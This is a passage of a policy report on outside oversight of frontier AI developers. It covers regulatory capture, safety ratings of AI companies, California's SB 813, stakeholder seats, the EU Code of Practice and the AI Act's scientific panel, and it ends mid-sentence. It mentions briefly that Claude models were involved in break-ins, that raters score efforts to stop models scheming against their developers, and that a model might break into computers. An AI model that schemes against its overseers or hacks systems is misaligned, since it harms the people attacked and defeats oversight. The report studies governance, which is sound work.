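In the United States, Grant and Grooms (2017), in *Do Nonprofits Encourage Environmental Compliance?*, matched yearly records of facilities under the Clean Water Act with the number of watershed groups nearby. Where there were more groups, facilities had fewer severe violations but also fewer government inspections. Grant and Grooms conclude that the groups deal directly with facilities and take over some of the government's work. Watershed groups do not form at random, so this result also depends on a statistical correction. If the result is right, regulators may reduce their own oversight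 when outside groups get involved. This saves public money while the groups do the job well, but if they lose their funding or access, the work may not get done.

### Applying the evidence to frontier AI

In most of these industries, outsiders could see the harm or a reliable measure of it. In China, contractors chosen by the environment ministry installed the meters, which were filmed around the clock. Frontier AI has no comparable measure, and the public cannot see a model's pre-release test results, how the developer uses the model internally or whether the company's security would stop a thief. The public learned of the Claude models' break-ins from Anthropic's disclosures.

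Harm must also happen often enough to show whether oversight works. Morantz had 353 deaths to study, and her estimate of the union effect still ranged from 29% to 83%. AI catastrophes should be far rarer. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year and a good guardian would halve it. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would be about 82% without the guardian and 90% with it, so getting through those years safely would be almost no evidence that the guardian had helped. Smaller harms such as fraud are common enough to measure, but a guardian that reduces fraud may still be bad at preventing catastrophes. There are also too few developers to run an experiment like the Chinese one.

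Crashes are also rare in aviation, so the industry learns from smaller problems. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) describes how, since 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration has waived most penalties for airlines and staff who report their own safety problems. One researcher put the total at about 900,000 reports. This success complicates the case for tripartism, because airlines reported more after the agency promised, in a 2001 rule, to keep the reports from third parties.

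But Reiss also describes how the same closeness can go wrong. An inspector apparently warned as early as 2003 about cracks in Southwest Airlines planes, and the agency did nothing because a senior inspector was close to the airline's management. Agency staff also told the airline about inspections in advance. A sensible compromise for AI would be to show near-miss reports to a few outsiders who must keep them confidential. If the number of reports then rose, that could be good news, as the higher number of minor injuries reported in union mines may have been.

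People also need to know that they have been harmed. Miners know when they are hurt, and customers see their electricity bills. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker, let alone which one, and a danger that has not yet caused damage has no victims to complain. During the Chinese experiment, other citizens made 271,859 complaints about pollution. Only 5,478, or 2%, were explicitly about violations by the monitored plants, which produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Most complaints were about smells or dirty water near people's homes. A system that relied on complaints about AI would probably receive many about offensive answers and very few about weak security or skipped tests.

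The shortage of expertise outside the firms is easier to fix. Coal miners knew their own mines, and consumer advocates could hire specialists in utility finance. A guardian for AI would have far fewer specialists to choose from. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, warn that an industry may win over the whole profession its regulator relies on for advice. Their remedies include cultivating diverse, independent experts and appointing devil's advocates inside agencies. Both cost money, but the example of the consumer advocates shows that a small office can be competent.

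Finally, pressure works only on firms that know how to comply. The Chinese plants could switch their equipment back on. A developer can likewise run a test it promised to run, or delay a release, but public pressure cannot make it use a safeguard that nobody has invented.

Of these conditions, observation is the most clearly unmet, and the others depend on it. Near-miss reports are useful only if someone can check that they are complete. People cannot object to test results they never hear about, and outside experts can do little with the company's own summary.

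The best substitute for a public meter is probably an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. The law would also have to require reports of incidents and near misses, which the evaluator could compare with the company's own records. The developer should not choose the evaluator or pay them directly, since pollution auditors in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more honestly when the firms they audited did neither. Employees could report some of the problems that these measures miss, as miners do, if the law protects them from retaliation.

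Access alone would not be enough. More than a third of the monitored Chinese plants broke their limits in 2019, even though anyone could look up the readings. An evaluator who finds a problem also needs the right to publish it or to take it to a regulator who has to respond.

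## The kinds of third party, and what outside ratings can do

Some of the outsiders who check on frontier developers can see a company's internal records, and some can speak freely about the company, but few can do both. It is useful to compare them by whom they answer to, what they are allowed to see, and what they can make happen.

### Who the third parties are

Raters score companies, mostly from documents the companies publish. Evaluators test models or safeguards, usually because the developer invited them. Auditors check whether a company has followed a rule or kept a promise, and a licensed verifier is an auditor approved by a government. Whistleblowers are current or former employees who report what they saw at work. Advocacy groups campaign for a cause. Trustees sit on a body that a developer set up to hold it to a stated purpose.

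| Kind | Answers to | May see | Can make happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Its funders and readers | Public documents and whatever companies volunteer | Publicity |
| Evaluator | Its own organisation and, by contract, the developer | What the contract allows | A private warning, sometimes a public report |
| Auditor | Whoever engaged it | Records within the scope of the audit | A finding that the company did or did not comply |
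| Licensed verifier | The licensing agency, and often a paying developer | Records within the scope of the audit | A finding that carries some official weight |
| Whistleblower | An employer, within limits set by law | Whatever the job involves | An investigation or a scandal |
| Advocacy group | Members and donors | Public documents and leaks | Campaigns, lobbying, sometimes a lawsuit |
| Trustee | The purpose written into the company's documents | What those documents entitle it to | Pressure on the board, or changes to it |
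| Guardian under tripartism | Its members, with rivals ready to replace it | Everything the regulator has | A better deal, or a prosecution |

An organisation can belong in more than one row, as a campaigning group does when it publishes ratings. Trustees are the least external kind of third party, since the developer usually writes the document that creates their role. None of the first seven kinds has all of a guardian's powers.

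### Why an auditor is not a guardian

Auditors look the most like guardians, because they can inspect a company's records and find it at fault. *Theorizing regulatory intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) helps distinguish auditors from guardians. It describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target that must follow the rules, and an intermediary who works between them. The intermediary may supply expertise, help the target put the rules into practice, monitor it, or give other people grounds to trust it. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, by the same three scholars, defines the role as assisting the regulator, the target or both.

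A guardian may also help the regulator, but it can act against the regulator's wishes. If the regulator seems too lenient, a guardian can take the company to court, while an auditor can only say so in a report. The outside auditor in the White House Accord is even less like a guardian, because it assists only the company.

The two also affect the cost of capture differently. In the earlier example, a firm had to spend 4 to win over the agency. If the agency relies on an auditor who costs only 1 to win over, the firm can evade the rules for 1, because the honest agency will approve its conduct based on the auditor's false report. A guardian who cost 1 would instead have raised the total to 5. The agency can prevent this evasion by rechecking some of the auditor's work, but then it needs much of the expertise it hoped to borrow.

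Who picks the auditor therefore matters a great deal. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. Government licensing is one way to address this selection problem.

### Licensed verifiers in California

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan to let private bodies certify AI models. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, wanted the attorney general to designate these bodies as "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

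*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, identified several weaknesses. The bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. The attorney general could accept or reject a certifier's plan but not change it. Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. The analysis also objected to the legal shield, because immunity weakens a company's reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear the loss. The committee still approved the bill by 10 votes to 0.

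Under that plan, certifiers would have competed to sell developers a valuable legal defence, so developers would have had a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier.

By the summer of 2026 the bill no longer included the shield. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version with a seven-member state commission that would write standards for AI audits. The members would be one representative of civil society, one of workers, two from AI businesses, an academic, the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board. The civil society and worker seats were the closest the bill came to tripartism, although the commission would mainly write standards rather than examine companies.

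The version of the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the commission. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit against one of the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to report their findings about any company.

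The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", but does not have to. CIO Dive reported that on the same day Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

Dropping the immunity removed the most dangerous part of the scheme, but also the main reason for a developer to join. A company might still want an approved audit to reassure customers or impress a jury, but a company with something to hide can decline to be audited.

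### Government examination as the backstop

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a different plan. It starts from the judgement that no healthy market in verification exists, so federal examiners would have to do the work first. They would check whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards. The government could later share the first check with private verifiers, but it would always do the second itself.

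ARI would introduce private verifiers in stages, separately for each kind of risk. At first, the government does all the examinations. Once an official certifies that enough competent verifiers exist, the developer chooses one to work alongside the government's examiners. In the last stage, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another, while federal examiners still do a share of the work to keep their skills. If private verifiers never become good enough, the government continues to do all the examinations.

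Using two examiners is useful because if a verifier flatters its client, an examiner the client did not choose may contradict it. Under ARI's plan, any marked difference between their assessments would prompt a review. Developers would pay fees through a fund run by the regulator. Passing an examination would not make a developer immune from lawsuits.

ARI's plan addresses the problem of a captured auditor much better than SB 813 does. It does less about a captured government. The plan assigns roles to officials, developers and accredited verifiers, but none to public interest groups, and officials would supervise every verifier. It also requires examiners to rotate, a remedy that Ayres and Braithwaite hoped tripartism would make unnecessary.

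### How the raters work

Raters don't need a licence or an invitation from the company they rate, so they are freer than any auditor to criticise it, but they usually know much less about it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest of the ratings. Its fourth edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas and then across the areas.

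Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored higher than a D+ on preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, but a developer could fairly complain that it loses credit for disagreeing with the institute.

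SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, now rates only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to 12 frameworks, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores each criterion from 0 to 100%. A framework that never mentions internal audit gets 0 for that criterion, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

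Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the standards come from much older industries. But a company that copied its rivals' best passage on each criterion would score 54%, so most could promise much more than they do. All 12 companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, a criterion that matters particularly for third parties.

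*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure instead. It gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for revealing information such as the sources of their training data, the computing power they used and how people use their models. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

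Part of that fall may be due to changes in the indicators, which the team revised for the first time in 2025. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but later stopped. The score also measures only openness, so IBM could keep its 95 even if the model it fully documented were dangerous.

### How different raters score the same company

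AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives a third set of overall scores for the leading American developers. It puts 27% of its weight on risk assessment and 21% on preventing models from scheming against their developers.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 27% |
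| OpenAI | C | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | F | 16% | 3% |

All three raters rank Anthropic first and xAI last of the five developers, but they disagree about the middle. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criteria but about a quarter as high on AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta does better with SaferAI because its framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and firmer monitoring plans, whereas the other raters also give credit for safety research and for the reports that accompany new models.

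The gap is wider on governance. SaferAI gave xAI's framework 16% and Google DeepMind's 12%, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C−. A company can promise good governance in its framework while outsiders see little sign of it in the company's conduct. A customer who wants to know whether xAI is better governed than Google DeepMind should probably trust the panel, while a lawyer who wants to know what xAI has committed to should read SaferAI's score.

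The three raters' agreement on which companies rank highest and lowest is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share sources. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records for part of its section on research. All three also read many of the same company documents. If Anthropic describes its practices more fully than it carries them out, all three will probably overrate it.

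The absolute numbers mean even less, because they depend on the standard. In an early exercise by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the best company met 82% of 42 recommended policies. No company scored even half that percentage on SaferAI's criteria.

### Do ratings discipline developers?

The Leverhulme Centre hoped that comparing companies would encourage a "race to the top". A rater cannot fine anyone, so the comparison works only if other people act on the scores.

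Journalists use these ratings. Fortune (2025) reported the poor marks that the Future of Life Institute gave for existential safety, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the July edition. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades to business customers as a reason to ask questions about suppliers, but warned that they do not certify how safely a model performs. Legislators have used ratings too. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index, in 2023, informed the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. That may be the most important effect any of these ratings has had, and it came through the law rather than by embarrassing companies.

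The best evidence of a direct effect comes from the transparency index's second edition. The team asked companies to submit reports, and they published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators each. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as that a company had used no human labour to create its training data. Other companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

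By 2025, however, Meta's score had halved and Mistral's had fallen by more than two-thirds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, ratings only push companies to disclose enough to rank in the middle, and they can do that with less disclosure when everyone discloses less.

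Safety frameworks have become weaker even as outside groups rated them. Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs during SaferAI's study, and both lost points. Google DeepMind had written that its safety case for a model "will be updated" through further testing, and changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026, explaining its reasons at length, and in July it kept its C+ and first place. Ratings did not stop frameworks from weakening, though they might have weakened further without them.

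It is harder to show that companies edit documents merely to raise their scores. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a fuller framework. But several developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law may have prompted Meta's update. Companies that wrote their own submissions for the transparency index, and discussed them with its team, scored considerably higher than the rest. The index is partly meant to encourage such disclosure, which is useful whatever the motive. But a company can also earn points for a promise that it later breaks.

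SaferAI's results show some signs of this. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may be more careful, or they may find it easy to promise strict precautions for dangerous models they do not expect to build soon. One of them, the Emirati company G42, came third overall with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. SaferAI disclosed this, and its help may well have improved the framework, but a rater that advises a company ends up rating work it helped to produce.

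California's SB 53 should make empty promises riskier, because the state can now penalise them. But the law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". A rating that rewards firm language gives the company a reason to keep "will", though probably a weaker one.

### What raters cannot see

The institute says it often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. It has to assume that official statements are true, and it does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely publish enough about it. Similarly, in the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, a framework can score well for having a danger threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch anything. Companies can also withhold what they used to share. In 2026 xAI failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since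 the index began.

Careful reading of public documents can still expose a company's failings. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of that framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability, and that the final version, published in August, omitted them. Anyone could establish this by comparing the documents and their dates. Learning why xAI removed the thresholds would require a right to see its internal records, and no rater has that right.

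## Which public interests get a seat

A law that gave outsiders the right to see a developer's internal records would have to specify which outsiders. The whole public can't take part, so someone has to represent it and stay answerable to it. People usually claim a seat on one of three grounds: the decision affects them, they understand the subject, or others chose them.

### Releasing a model that can hack

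Suppose a developer wants to release a model that finds and exploits flaws in widely used software. The model would help both people who attack software and people who repair it, so delaying its release would also delay some repairs.

If the criterion is being affected, the seats go to hospitals, water companies and small firms with old software, because criminals would probably attack them first. The volunteers who maintain free software also have a claim because they would have to fix the flaws the model finds. If the criterion is expertise, the seats go to security researchers, who can judge whether the model does more than existing tools, though many of them work for developers or want early access. If the criterion is being chosen, the seats might go to a union official, a delegate from a consumer federation and a few citizens drawn by lot.

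These people would ask for different things. A hospital might want six months to update its systems, while a security researcher might want the model right away. No test can settle how much risk to a hospital is worth accepting for faster repairs elsewhere, and experts have no special authority to decide that, so the citizens can help decide even though they may know little about software.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted democratic groups to act as guardians, with public money to hire experts. Such groups would be both democratically chosen and expert, but they would leave out people who have no organisation to represent them.

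### The candidates

| Candidate | Case for a seat | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | AI may change or end their jobs, and unions already have elected officers | Many workers have no union |
| Consumers | They use the products and suffer from fraud and bad advice | They may care more about price than about remote dangers |
| Civil rights groups | A biased model can harm minorities who would lose any vote | They often have few technical staff |
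| Creators | Developers train models on their work | Payment for that work has little to do with safety |
| Businesses that build on the models | They inherit a model's faults and notice them early | They may fear losing access if they complain |
| Open-source developers | Rules written for giant companies can shut them out | Nobody can recall a model once they publish it |
| Groups concerned with catastrophe | They study dangers that have no victims yet | Few people can check their claims |
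| People outside the developer's country | Cyberattacks and pandemics cross borders | They have no vote where the developer is regulated |
| Future people | They would live with an irreversible mistake | They cannot choose or dismiss anyone |

The case for giving civil rights groups a seat does not depend on how many people share their concerns. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that most people may overlook a threat that falls on a marginalised group, even when it affects an interest everyone shares, such as freedom from harassment. A vote among all users would miss such a threat.

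Future people are the hardest to represent, because anyone who speaks for them is self-appointed. The best alternative is probably to seat people whose reasoning others can check, and to treat them as experts rather than delegates. People abroad are easier to represent because their own governments and organisations can speak for them, but a national regulator has little reason to invite those bodies.

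### Ways of choosing

The simplest way to fill the seats is for the regulator to appoint people, as the European Commission does for the AI Act's advisory forum. An official can balance the interests represented and check candidates' qualifications. But a regulator that wants to avoid conflict will pick people who are unlikely to challenge it, and one captured by the industry will pick people who favor the industry.

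A peak body, which is a federation of the groups in a field, can elect the representative instead of the regulator choosing one. This suits workers, whose unions already have federations, but no obvious federation covers both illustrators and people who worry about engineered viruses. Election by a peak body also favours established groups, and a newcomer with an unwelcome message may wait years for a seat.

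An open contest, in which groups compete for the seat under published criteria and losers can try again, comes closest to contestable guardianship, but it favors groups with money to campaign. A law can sometimes avoid choosing a group by letting any group take part. The Roosevelt Institute (2016) describes how, under America's Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, any local group could examine a bank's record of lending to poor and minority borrowers and challenge it. Banks needed a good record to get mergers approved, so they negotiated with the groups. This approach works only when the evidence is safe for everyone to see.

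A citizens' jury is a randomly selected group of people who hear from experts, deliberate and recommend a policy. A company cannot cultivate jurors in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. However, whoever sets the question has great influence over the answer. Cohen and Suzor make this criticism of juries and panels that AI companies run themselves. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. In such exercises, the company usually decides which questions to ask and whether to follow the advice. Juries also disband, so they cannot check a year later whether a developer kept its promise.

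A permanent public advocate is a government office that argues for one group, like the consumer advocates in electricity regulation. In *Perilous Proxies*, Stein calls these offices proxy advocates and notes that the states still use them, whereas the federal ones created in the 1970s were short-lived. Both advocate offices and seats for outsiders can lose their funding if they annoy powerful people. According to the Roosevelt Institute, President Johnson's War on Poverty had set up more than 1,600 local boards with places for poor residents by 1968. Local politicians and businesses fought them, and by 1974 the most active programmes had lost most of their funding.

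### Designs from insurance and banking

American insurance regulators have tried both official advocates and outside groups. Daniel Schwarcz compares the two in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* and treats support for outside groups as a form of tripartism. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, has 23 funded consumer representatives for 2026, from organisations such as Consumer Reports and United Policyholders. They have a recognised place in the association's discussions, but the regulators they are supposed to watch fund them.

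According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, Schwarcz concludes that consumer representatives do best when they share a purpose and a focus, and when their organisations have both legitimacy and expertise. Policyholders mostly want the same things, such as fair prices and prompt payment of claims, but the groups that might get a seat in AI oversight want different things. A single representative of "the public" would have to settle their disagreements in private before the negotiation began, so several seats with narrower remits would probably work better.

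The law professor Saule Omarova has proposed a Public Interest Council for finance. Writing in The American Prospect after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, she describes a body that Congress would create outside the executive branch. Its members would be academics, respected public figures who hold no office, and representatives of consumer and public interest groups, all strictly independent of banks and regulators. It could subpoena documents, hold hearings, ask agencies to deal with a problem and advise on new rules. It would report publicly to Congress but could not make rules or enforce them.

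Omarova's council would have the same access to information as a guardian, but a more limited seat at the table and no power to prosecute. She thinks it could achieve much through publicity. In her account, the bank's executives and supervisors could plainly see its problems, and the supervisors had the tools to act but chose not to. A council could have forced them to explain why.

For AI, the council's subpoena power would be its most valuable feature, and strict independence would be the hardest to achieve. Appointments also matter, because a president or Congress hostile to regulation could choose members who would not use the subpoena power.

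### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU tried to give many interests a seat when it drafted its general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) offered no payment and set different terms for different groups. Developers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Academics and other experts could live anywhere but took part as individuals. Civil society groups had to be present in the EU and prove, for example with membership records, that they represented the people they spoke for. This rule helps keep out front groups, but an organisation speaking for Kenyans or for future generations would struggle to pass it.

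Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office appointed independent experts, who led four working groups and wrote the drafts, and every participant could comment on them. Developers also had dedicated workshops with those experts in each round. The office's reason was that the Code was mainly for developers to follow. Under the AI Act, the office may invite developers to help draw up a code, while others "may support the process".

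Both sides complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. They did outnumber developers, but *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, describes how little most of them could do. In the online meetings they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the organisers normally considered the top ten. A representative of European writers, who never received a full list of participants, wrote down the names she saw on her screen to find possible allies. The AI Office had promised everyone minutes of the developers' workshops, but participants said they never got them. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, where it was told that only minor changes were still possible.

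Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and some of its sources were anonymous. But the AI Office's own call confirms the most important difference, the developers' private workshops. The investigation also found that the consultants who helped run the process had commercial ties to Microsoft, Google and other developers. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups decided to take this to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management they consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The ties matter more if, as insiders said, the consultants summarised the written comments for the drafters.

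Access became more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. They argued that officials had come to judge the Code by how many big companies signed it, which let those companies bargain by threatening not to sign. Civil society groups could make no similar threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while other groups stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them.

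The final Code appeared in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that 24 developers had signed by March 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that Meta still refused. Authors, performers and publishers complained in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) that the Code ignored their core concerns despite their detailed work on it. The human rights group WITNESS saw progress, judging by the title of its piece *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told IAPP that legislators had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, but that developers had "obtained important concessions".

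Correcting the Code afterwards is difficult. When a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempted developers from a duty to record energy use, the Commission replied that it could not amend the Code, only judge it adequate or inadequate as a whole. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

### Present harms and catastrophe

The hardest argument over the Code was about which risks developers must look for. The second draft listed systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, separately from a weaker list of risks to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the weaker list, and it was on that list in the third draft.

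This looks like capture, and it meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since the industry pushed for a change and got it. But the drafters had their own reason, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. A developer cannot know every use of its model, so a company that builds a hiring tool, for example, should answer for discrimination by that tool. This reason is respectable but incomplete, because a bias that enters during training can reach every product built on the model. The final Code still leaves fundamental rights off its list of specified risks, but developers must draw up their own list of other risks that could be systemic.

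Groups concerned with present harms have the better evidence. They can point to people who have been harmed, such as claimants whom a biased welfare system has treated unfairly, and those people can say whether a remedy works. These groups also reasonably worry that talk of future disasters lets companies look responsible while changing nothing about the products they sell today.

Groups concerned with catastrophe point out that some mistakes cannot be corrected. A court can compensate someone who unfairly lost a job, but compensation is little use after an engineered pandemic. Regulators who wait for victims before acting on such a danger will act too late. But this argument can justify almost any precaution, so these groups should have to say what evidence would change their minds.

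The two sides compete for places on mandatory lists and for regulators' time. They also disagree about some remedies. For example, restricting the release of open models may reduce misuse but also make it harder for independent researchers to look for bias. Yet they often want the same things from developers, including outside testing and honest records. In the Corporate Europe Observatory investigation, a policy head at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risk, criticised the Commission for favouring big technology companies, as the rights groups did.

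Groups would compete less for seats if the seats varied with the decision. Hospitals and specialists in catastrophic risk have strong claims to a seat when the decision is whether to release a model that can hack computer systems. Unions and civil rights groups have stronger claims if employers will use the model to sort job applications.

### Does every seated group become a faction?

Sceptics may argue that any group with a seat ends up serving its own members, staff or beliefs. American experience partly supports this view. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts and legislators gave more groups a role in regulators' decisions, and the Roosevelt Institute notes that by the late twentieth century people regarded this as a failure that produced gridlock and invited capture.

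Wansley (2019) accepts that groups pursue their own interests and argues that lawmakers can use this. In his account of "virtuous capture", laws that strengthened rival interest groups led to rules on air bags, toxic waste and climate change that powerful industries had previously blocked. This approach depends on choosing rivals whose interests align with the public's. A law that strengthened creators, for example, might win them royalties without making any model safer.

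The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, is more hopeful about broad interests such as those of consumers. He finds that groups representing these interests organise more easily than theorists expect and gain influence because others see them as legitimate. A group that visibly puts its own interests first would risk losing that influence.

Sceptics are right that no group represents the whole public. Each group with a seat should therefore have to disclose its funders and compete for the seat again after a few years. The regulator should make the final decision and publish its reasons, including why it rejected any group's requests.

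## Standing before the regulator under the EU AI Act

An outsider has standing before a regulator if their complaint obliges the regulator to respond, at least by deciding whether to act. A right to be consulted is weaker, because the regulator chooses when to ask and may ignore the answer. Anyone can also write to a regulator, but the regulator might not read the letter.

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders several ways to take part in oversight, most of them through the European Commission. As an overview by the Future of Life Institute explains, only the Commission can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A group that fails to persuade the Commission to act can't ask a national regulator to fine the developer instead.

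| Route | Who can use it | What it can concern | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | A risky general-purpose model | Decide within two weeks whether to act |
| Advisory forum | Its appointed members | Whatever the Commission or the AI Board asks about | Nothing |
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build products on a model | A developer's duties for its models | Examine the complaint |
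| General complaint | Anyone | Mainly AI systems, such as chatbots | Take it into account |
| Collective action | Approved consumer bodies | Breaches that may harm consumers | Give a judgment (in court) |

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

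The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing members of the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects members for their expertise after an open call. It must choose one to three from each EU country, and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable people apply. Up to a fifth of members can come from elsewhere. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. They serve for two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew them.

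Panel members are chosen for their expertise and sit as individuals, not as representatives. A trade union or patients' group therefore has no place on the panel unless one of its people qualifies as an expert. The Commission also chooses the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and splits the secretariat's work between the AI Office and the Commission's own research centre. Because the panel depends so heavily on the Commission, it is better placed to help the Commission than to challenge it.

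### How a qualified alert works

Members can start preparing an alert without the Commission's permission. They will probably do this work unpaid, since the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

If at least three panel members want a hearing with outside groups to gather evidence, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. To get a developer's internal documents, the panel must ask the AI Office. A rapporteur (the member leading the task) makes the request with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the developer, but only the rapporteur and up to two colleagues may read them.

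Article 90 of the Act allows the panel to issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the category of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. An alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons.

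At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for the alert. If it relies on confidential documents, at least 28 of those voting for it will be trusting colleagues' accounts of evidence they have not seen. The European Commission justified the high threshold by the consequences an alert could have for a developer. An alert backed by most of the EU's chosen experts would be hard to dismiss as one researcher's obsession. But assembling a majority takes time, and there may be little of it if a model has already started breaking into other people's computers. The panel can adopt rules for voting by silence, which might speed up the vote.

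The AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. It can ask the panel for more information first, and the two weeks do not start until it considers the alert complete. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, where the member states sit, and appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. It can then do any of the following:

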